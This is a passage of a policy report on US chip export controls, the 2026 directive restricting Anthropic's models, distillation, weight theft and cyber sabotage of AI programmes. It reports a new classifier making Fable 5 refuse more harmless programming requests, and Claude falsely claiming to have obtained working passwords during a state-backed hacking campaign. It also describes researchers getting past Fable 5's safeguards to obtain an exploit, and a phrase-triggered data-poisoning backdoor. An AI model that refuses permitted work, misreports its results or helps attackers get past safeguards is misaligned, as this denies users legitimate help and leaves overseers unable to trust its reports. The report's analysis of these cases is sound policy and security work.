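More specific evidence came in November 2026, when a new American rule took effect on renting chips abroad, which Moonshot had relied on. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of its usual six, if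 it loses all foreign computing power. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Reuters' source said that the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss. Moonshot has looked for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. Instead it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing base model with 750 billion weights. One source said that American defences against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the rental rule could push GLM-5.5's launch into 2027.

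The sources are anonymous, and neither company had confirmed their accounts when the article appeared. If the accounts are right, the longer interval between releases would by itself increase China's average lag. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and each new model stayed as close behind the Americans as the last, releasing every 12 months instead of every six would add three months to the average lag on Epoch AI's measure, because each model would remain China's best for longer. In practice, DeepSeek, Alibaba or another company could release models in the meantime and offset part of that increase.

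### Why can't the measured lag settle the question?

A small lag does not prove that the controls failed. Chinese developers kept training on chips they had stockpiled or rented abroad, so a new rule could affect their models only after a delay. Many people took Kimi K3 as proof of failure, but it apparently depended on a rental business that the controls did not effectively restrict until four months after the model's release. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence of a gap in the rules than of what Chinese developers can do without American chips.

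A persistent lag does not prove that the controls worked, either. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first broad controls, so the controls cannot explain why OpenAI reached that level first. American developers also had more money and an earlier start. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese lag was longest behind GPT-4 and shortened afterwards, even though the United States tightened the rules. ChatGPT prompted a surge of Chinese investment in the same period, which would have shortened the lag under almost any policy, so the shorter lag is not good evidence that the controls helped China catch up.

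The ideal comparison would be with a China that had the same engineers and money but free access to chips, and no such country exists. Epoch AI's index does not allow even a crude comparison of China before and after the controls, because its data begin in January 2023.

The chip estimates given earlier suggest that, without the controls, China would have between two and five times as much new computing power, before counting rented chips. If the true factor is three, the formula gives an added lag of five to eight months from the controls, which is about as long as the whole measured lag. The measurements are therefore consistent with the controls accounting for nearly all of the lag, or for very little of it if copying makes up for most of the missing compute.

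Comparing Chinese companies may give better evidence in 2027. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad, while DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. If the rental rule matters, Moonshot should fall behind both DeepSeek and the American developers. The comparison would still be imperfect, because American developers strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and Moonshot and DeepSeek may have relied on distillation to different degrees.

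### Should Washington tighten or loosen the controls?

There is no direct test of whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, so both sides rely on forecasts. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argues that the controls should be judged over the long run. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could still gather 100,000 chips for one developer, enough to match the largest American training clusters of the time. But by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions, and he expects China's mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips to be inadequate for that.

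His count understates the shortage because it treats all chips alike. About 1.9 million of China's chips are H20s or similar, and even 1.9 million H20s would do only as much arithmetic as 285,000 H100s. His claim that China can concentrate its chips has less support so far. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Qwen3-Max, one of the larger Chinese training runs of 2025, used about a thirtieth as much computation as Grok 4. Chinese companies compete with one another for chips, and Beijing would have to take chips from some developers to give another a cluster as large as the American ones.

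The long-run argument depends on a minimum scale below which a developer drops out, but the formula has no such threshold. In the table above, even a hundredfold disadvantage delays a developer by less than three years. If that is right, China would reach each new capability later but would still reach it. The growth of post-training also makes a single giant cluster less important, because much of the work consists of having the model attempt tasks, which separate data centres can do at the same time. Total compute would then be the main constraint, and China is short of that too.

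Anyone can explain away disappointing results now by forecasting that the controls will work later. A testable version of that forecast would be that the lag lengthens from about 2027, as the stockpiles run out. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are consistent with this, but that evidence covers only a few weeks.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) bases its case for loosening the controls on the claim that AI progress has reached a plateau. If no one is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all mental tasks, delaying China by a few years will not give the United States a permanent advantage. Strict controls then mainly cost American companies sales and leave the Chinese market to Chinese chips. The article adds that leading models have become hard to tell apart and that Z.ai built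 GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips.

The plateau claim has not held up. Epoch AI's frontier kept rising at a steady 14 points a year, and the best American model gained about nine points between August 2025 and April 2026. A real plateau would also lengthen the follower's lag in the formula. If usable compute only doubled each year, a tenfold compute disadvantage would leave the follower 3.3 years behind instead of 10 to 17 months, although each of those years would matter less.

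The argument about sales does not depend on a plateau, and Huawei's growing market share gives it some support, although Beijing's limits on imports weaken it. The example of GLM-5 is less persuasive. Regardless of its coding skills, the model scored nearly nine points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month, and on Epoch AI's index it matched the American frontier of about six months earlier. Nine months after the article cited Z.ai as proof that Chinese chips were enough, the company's next flagship was late, and the new limits on renting American chips threatened to delay it further.

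## Can the models themselves be kept from a rival?

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to build its own models, but they don't stop it from using or copying American ones. In June 2026 the US government tried to prevent this too by putting two of Anthropic's models under export control.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners for defensive work.

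Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). The letter also covered deemed exports, which occur when someone shows controlled technology to a foreigner. Export law treats this as exporting the technology to that person's country, even if both people are in California, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

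Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

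Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have used a domestic model to get everything in the Amazon report, even with Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter two days after the directive.

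Anthropic cut off Americans, which the directive did not require, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality. An online service can usually detect which country a customer is connecting from, but that does not show whether a customer in Boston is Canadian or American, and a business account may serve employees of several nationalities. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

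Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check his account.

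### Is using a model an export?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, the kind that BIS had used to stop the H20. Using such a letter for a chip was routine, because a chip sent to Shanghai is clearly an export. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two powers that Lutnick relied on. A section of the 2018 export control act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries.

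Mayer Brown finds the directive new in several respects. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but the letter appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled technology. Under the regulations, technology means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name that item. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner.

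The most doubtful step was treating remote use as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only text, while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that using software over a network in this way is not an export. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

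These objections are strong. BIS itself took a safer course in November, when it responded to Chinese companies renting chips abroad by controlling the supply and use of the chips. But a court could accept that a model able to attack computer networks falls under export law and still reject the worldwide scope of this order. The government lifted the controls before the case could resolve much.

### How access returned

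Access came back in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. The letter did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated over its foreign partners.

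Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for releasing models. It got no lasting assurance in return, since Lutnick, as Spencer Fane notes, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement without setting criteria for doing so or granting a right to a hearing.

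An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release. The scheme became less voluntary after the directive. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Such staged releases may be the lasting result of the episode, and they can keep the newest model from most foreign users for some weeks without any export rule.

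### What the allies concluded

The directive treated Britain the same as China. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused. At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron of France said his side would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. He also discussed with the other leaders and several chief executives how allies might get advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, called for measures to make Europe less dependent to be adopted quickly.

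The European Commission had presented those measures on 3 June, before the directive, with the aim of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports an investment target of €422 billion over a decade, though the Commission has not said where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement to use European suppliers. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German research institute ifo, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

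The Decoder found European researchers divided. Some wanted joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Woodward and Rogoyski take a position between the two. They think almost no country can keep pace with the leaders in training, because the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, but that countries can feasibly run models on their own hardware and negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the supplier, since Anthropic had not wanted to cut anyone off.

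In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis reads the directive as a response, perhaps a clumsy one, to a security worry, and disputes the popular description of it as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right about the intention, but a hospital or ministry that loses a model overnight has the same problem whatever the motive. The directive showed allies that Washington could cut them off by accident, which is arguably a better reason to keep a second supplier than a deliberate threat would be.

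### What a model's outputs can teach

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China even before June, so Chinese developers who used it were already getting around the company's rules. American developers and officials say their main purpose was distillation.

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them. This gives the developer high-quality examples. A full record of how a strong model found and fixed a bug, for instance, gives the weaker model a successful attempt to learn from. Without it, the developer would have to pay an expert to write one, or let its own model fail many times before it succeeded. The developer can also ask the stronger model to compare two of the weaker model's answers, then train the weaker model to make answers like the better one more likely.

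A model's answers don't contain its weights, its training code or the engineering that lets thousands of chips work together. They usually leave out much of its reasoning too, because several American developers show users only a summary. A model trained to imitate these answers also tends to do worse on problems unlike its examples, and it has no examples of anything the original model can't do.

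Distillation cannot replace the initial training on text. If 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The developer still needs a capable base model and enough chips to train it. Distillation mostly saves work in post-training, but the saving could be large because post-training takes up so much of the leading American companies' compute.

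### The accusations and the response

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so a developer has to spot patterns across many accounts to notice such a campaign. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have made stronger models, accounted for roughly three million together, so the volume of copying is a poor guide to how good the copier's model will be. OpenAI told members of a House committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models by new and disguised methods.

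The White House also made the accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and he wrote on X that they used tens of thousands of proxies. AP (2026) reports that the administration promised to work with American companies to identify the campaigns. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, approved by a House committee on 22 April, that would list the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions on them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

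The fullest official account came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

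China's embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model had absorbed some AI-written text from the open web. That would explain why DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which critics had taken as proof of copying. DeepSeek's answer does not cover the accounts that Anthropic says it found later.

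The evidence that the companies copied is much stronger than the evidence of how much they gained. Kratsios himself wrote in his memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though they can look comparable on selected tests. In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) claims a much larger effect. He argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a few months because it takes that long to distil a model and release the result. Without distillation, he thinks, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

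A steady lag doesn't show this, because the formula in the previous section gives a constant lag for any follower with a constant disadvantage in compute, even if it copies nothing. Better evidence would come from comparing a Chinese developer's progress before and after it lost access to the outputs of American models. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be the first such case, but Z.ai was also about to lose rented chips. For now, it is reasonable to think that distillation shortens the lag, probably by more in programming and other tasks where a good example is easy to recognise. It is also reasonable to distrust any figure for how much it shortens the lag.

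### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

A rival that stole the weights would get the whole model, including abilities that no customer had thought to try. It could also retrain the model to remove the safeguards. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The rival would still need chips to run the model for many users, and would not learn how to build its successor. As better models came out, the stolen copy would lose most of its value within a year or so.

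RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades a developer's defences by the attackers they could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers whom the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

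A developer that wants to keep its weights from China needs at least SL4, and SL5 if Beijing makes the theft a priority. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. Its policy expressly did not cover states that target the company specifically, which puts its aim at roughly SL3. This estimate is based on the company's stated aim, not an independent test, and Anthropic's security may have improved since.

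Other accounts are more alarming but harder to check. Mahmood cites a 2025 report in which unnamed employees joked that their company was China's leading AI lab because spies saw everything it did. Insiders also reportedly believe that states regularly steal frontier weights. No public case confirms this. Mahmood adds that developers spend too little on protection because they bear its cost while the country bears much of the loss from theft. That argument doesn't depend on the anecdotes. Congress has told the Pentagon to draw up security standards for AI, but the standards have no deadline and bind only direct military contractors.

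The clearest proven theft was of know-how. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. He had boasted of his experience with Google's platform for linking ten thousand chips and proposed to replicate the platform in China. Such knowledge may keep its value longer than model weights because it also helps in building later models.

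Mahmood sees foreign staff as a serious danger and cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. The figure shows how much American developers depend on these researchers at least as clearly as it shows a risk. Vetting everyone with access to the most valuable secrets would be more precise than restricting staff by nationality. For two weeks, the June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models.

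### Weights that anyone can download

None of these protections applies once a developer publishes a model's weights. When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the company can add a classifier, as Anthropic did, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and only those who choose to install a correction will get it.

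A government can forbid its own companies to publish model weights, but it has to do so before they are released. American export law generally does not cover published technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government cannot control their release. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability as the models he had blocked (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office).

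Anthropic's tests suggest that they did for the exploit in the Amazon report. They did not for the full abilities of Mythos 5, since even Kimi K3, released a month later, was well behind the leading American models at hacking. A control on a closed model is therefore useful until an open model catches up, which takes roughly four to seven months by the measurements given earlier. Open models may take longer to match the most advanced attacks.

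Open models also give allies an alternative if the United States cuts off access to its own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of 20 H200s. Three servers would hold that many, and would have cost under $1 million in late 2025. A ministry could run a copy that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw, though it would have to trust a Chinese model and would have no right to the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call this hedge both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume.

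A head start of four to seven months could still be valuable if software makers and network operators used it to fix the flaws that the new model finds. They need access to the model to do that, and many of them are in allied countries. Under the directive they lost access too, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the allies' cyber capabilities.

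## What could cyber sabotage do to a rival's AI programme?

A government that cannot keep chips and models from a rival could try sabotage instead. There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged another country's AI project, but a successful operation might stay secret.

The nearest documented case is from October 2024, when ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. It called reports of more than $10 million in damage exaggerated, but later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case suggests that an insider can disrupt training, but it doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service could do so from outside.

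### What an attacker could damage

| Target | Possible damage | Cost to the developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden faults in the finished model | Retraining, lost trust in the model | Researchers have shown it on small models |
| Training software | Crashes, or slightly wrong calculations | Wasted compute, misleading experiments | The ByteDance case; older sabotage of scientific software |
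| Chips | Early failure or hidden faults | Less compute until replacements arrive | Conjecture |
| Power and cooling | A shutdown or damaged equipment | Delay, possibly for months | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid, but no known case at an AI data centre |
| Suppliers | Late or faulty parts, compromised updates | Slower expansion, lost trust in equipment | Common in other industries |

Sabotage that only crashes a training run would do little damage. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model's weights, so after a crash they lose only the work done since the last copy. Large runs also break down often without any sabotage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours, yet the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. An attacker who caused another ten crashes would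 barely have delayed it.

Quiet corruption could do much more damage. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and an attacker starts to corrupt it on day 30. If the engineers notice on day 60 and have a clean copy from day 30, they lose a month and 7.2 million chip-hours, worth about $14 million at $2 an hour. If they have deleted the older copies, or can't tell when the corruption began, they may have to start again and lose two months. They also have to find the cause before they can trust a new run.

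Developers measure a model's errors throughout training, so they would probably notice a large fault quickly. A small fault might be mistaken for bad luck or a poor design choice, but would usually do less harm. Two kinds of sabotage could be both harmful and hard to detect. One is a planted fault that appears only in response to a particular phrase, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to such a phrase. The other is corrupting experiments, which could lead researchers to abandon a good idea and never return to it. Nobody has shown that a state can do either to a frontier developer, and the damage would be very hard to measure.

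### Losing a whole data centre

The most alarming public claims concern a data centre's power, cooling and other essential equipment. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that all the leading American AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese sabotage, probably including those still under construction. The report describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

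Gladstone AI redacted key details, including how the $20,000 attack would work. That is sensible if the weakness is real, but outsiders can't check the cost or judge how easily an operator could prevent the attack. The report's explanation for the long outage is easier to assess: many of the parts come mostly or entirely from China and have long waiting lists. Beijing could prolong the outage by delaying replacements.

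China would be less exposed to an American attack of this kind because its own factories make much of the equipment. Advanced chips are the exception. Export controls might prevent a Chinese operator that lost ten thousand Nvidia chips from buying more, so sabotaging chips would do more damage while the controls are in force.

Losing one site would matter less to a country than to the developer using it. An attack that permanently removed a tenth of a country's computing power would set the country back two to three and a half weeks, and one that removed half would set it back three to five months. These are rough estimates from the formula given earlier for the lag caused by a compute shortage. Repairs would reduce the delays, and developers could move some of their work to other sites. The estimates are too low if the lost site was the only one large enough for a particular run.

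### How much time did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Stuxnet is the main precedent for sabotaging a strategic programme through its computers. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. American and Israeli planners reportedly built it to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. It targeted the plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. The worm interfered with the equipment that controlled the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings.

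In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, infer that these had broken and suggest the Stuxnet worm as a possible cause. This centrifuge model often failed, but they found more breakage than expected. The cause remains uncertain. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a technical analysis of the worm, notes that nobody knows how many of the plant's controllers were infected, and that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause.

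Estimates of the delay range from more than five years to none.

| Who | Effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, a security company | A delay of possibly five years or more |
| An estimate quoted by Lewis | A delay of 18 months to two years |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Slower expansion of the plant, but no delay in building up enriched uranium |
| Lindsay | At best, a temporary slowdown in enrichment |
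| Barzashka | No significant setback, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |

Lewis (2020), an article in an American intelligence journal, gives the second estimate but says only that the operation "purportedly" had this effect. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and his colleagues worked, gave its assessment in a 2011 report quoted by Dawn.

Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) makes the strongest case that Stuxnet did Iran little harm. She relied on international inspectors' inventories, which show that the plant's performance improved every year, even while Stuxnet was supposedly breaking centrifuges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her conceding that growth might have been even faster without Stuxnet. As with the chip controls, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

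According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This increase does not rule out a delay, because a stockpile can keep growing even if many centrifuges break, but it makes a setback of five years hard to believe. The evidence fits a delay of some months, or none at all.

Barzashka thinks Iran may have gained from the attack because it guarded its nuclear sites more carefully afterwards, while other countries wrongly believed that the programme had suffered a major setback. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello, Jon Lindsay adds that Iran got free help once the worm became public, because security experts around the world analysed it and fixed the flaws it used.

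Lindsay's letter also notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the intelligence agencies' existing staff and equipment. Despite these resources, the planners chose to make enrichment less efficient rather than cause a catastrophic breakdown. Lindsay infers that they were worried about discovery. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that such attacks are harder than many people assume, and that they slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones. That is less encouraging for a government planning to sabotage China's AI programme, because China has far more money and technical skill than Iran had.

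### fast16 and false results

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published research on fast16, a program that comes closer to what an attacker might do to AI training. According to The Hacker News (2026), it dates from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It could spread through a facility so that all the computers there produced equivalent errors. Repeating a calculation on a second computer would then have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

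Reversemode (2026), a security researcher's site, also has an analysis of the part of the program that interferes with physics simulations. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, accuses the Americans of publishing the research to intimidate countries in the Middle East, but accepts that it is technically very good. The program's existence and purpose are therefore well established, even among people who disagree about the politics.

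It is less certain who wrote fast16 and who its victims were. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne found signs of American development, and that fast16 was mentioned in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. In *Fast16 Malware*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) judges that it was probably American and was used against Iran. Reversemode considers the Iranian connection plausible, partly because Iranian scientists had publicly mentioned using one of the simulation programs in question. SecurityWeek dates an attack to 2005, but Antiy describes 2005 only as the year the program was compiled. It is not publicly known what damage fast16 did, if any.

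Like a simulation of an explosion, AI training consists of enormous numbers of calculations that no person can check by hand. But an engineer may not learn that a simulation is wrong until a physical test fails, while an AI developer can test a model during training. Small AI research experiments are more like the simulation, because a wrong result may look like an idea that didn't work.

### Speed, intensity and control

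Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a general explanation for why operations like Stuxnet achieve less than people expect. Attackers have to find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed, exploit it without being noticed, gain control, and keep it until they have caused the intended damage. If the victim discovers them, it can remove their software and repair the weakness.

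Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how badly it damages each target and how many targets it hits. Control is how well the attackers command the system and the consequences. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Attacking more systems makes discovery more likely. Greater control takes longer and usually means a narrower attack. Stuxnet combined substantial damage with careful control, and it took about five years to develop. It still spread well beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010.

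Maschmeyer tested the argument on five Russian operations against Ukraine. He chose a case in which the attackers had unusual advantages, such as a shared language and spies in Ukrainian institutions. Four of the five show the pattern.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, undone within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption, undone within 6 hours |
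| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption, undone within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting loss of data, including to unintended victims |

The slowest operation had one of the shortest effects. NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and many other countries, caused lasting damage, but its makers lost control of it.

Operations this slow are poorly suited to sabotaging a training run. If a run lasts three months and the developer releases a major model every six months, an operation that began with the run and took 19 months would be ready only after several later runs had finished. A three-month operation might be ready just before the run ended, but the attackers would have had little time to learn how the developer's software worked.

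Attackers could break in years before they plan to cause damage, but they would then have to stay hidden while the developer changed its software, replaced its chips and moved work between sites. Power and cooling systems suit this approach better because they change much more slowly than training software. However, damage to them is more obvious, and operators can start repairs at once.

Slowing a whole country would be harder still, because the attackers would need to sabotage several companies. If they had a 20% chance of being caught at each of five companies, and the chances were independent, they would be caught at least once about two-thirds of the time. The first discovery would also lead the other companies to search their own systems.

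Maschmeyer (2022) concludes that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Stopping a rival believed to be months away from a decisive AI system would be such a goal. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's assessment of their usefulness leaves out several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, takes weeks or months to carry out operations that could help within hours. It attributes the delay to an organisation inherited from an intelligence agency, not to the technology.

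Reorganisation could remove some of the delay, but attackers would still have to learn how an unfamiliar data centre works. A bigger weakness is that Maschmeyer's evidence covers only operations that came to light. Researchers took about two decades to explain fast16 publicly, and other operations may never come to light. His trade-off is therefore a better guide to conspicuous attacks than to ones that stay hidden. It is still a good reason to doubt that a government could reliably stop a particular training run at short notice.

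### What changes when AI does the hacking

AI systems that can attack networks might ease the trade-off by doing quickly what used to take skilled people months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported the best-known case, a campaign it calls GTG-1002, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

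The campaign was espionage, not sabotage, but breaking into a network is an early step in both. If Anthropic's account is right, AI did most of that work for about 30 targets. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic did not publish enough technical evidence for outsiders to confirm the account.

AISI's tests show that AI models' ability to carry out cyber attacks has grown quickly. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network described earlier. With the same limit on how much text each model could process, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps in the later tests of Kimi K3, which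 suggests another large jump, though those tests may have had a different limit.

AISI also built a seven-step attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run cooling and power equipment. The most recent models in that study completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. Those models predate Claude Mythos Preview and the other large advances of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of the year.

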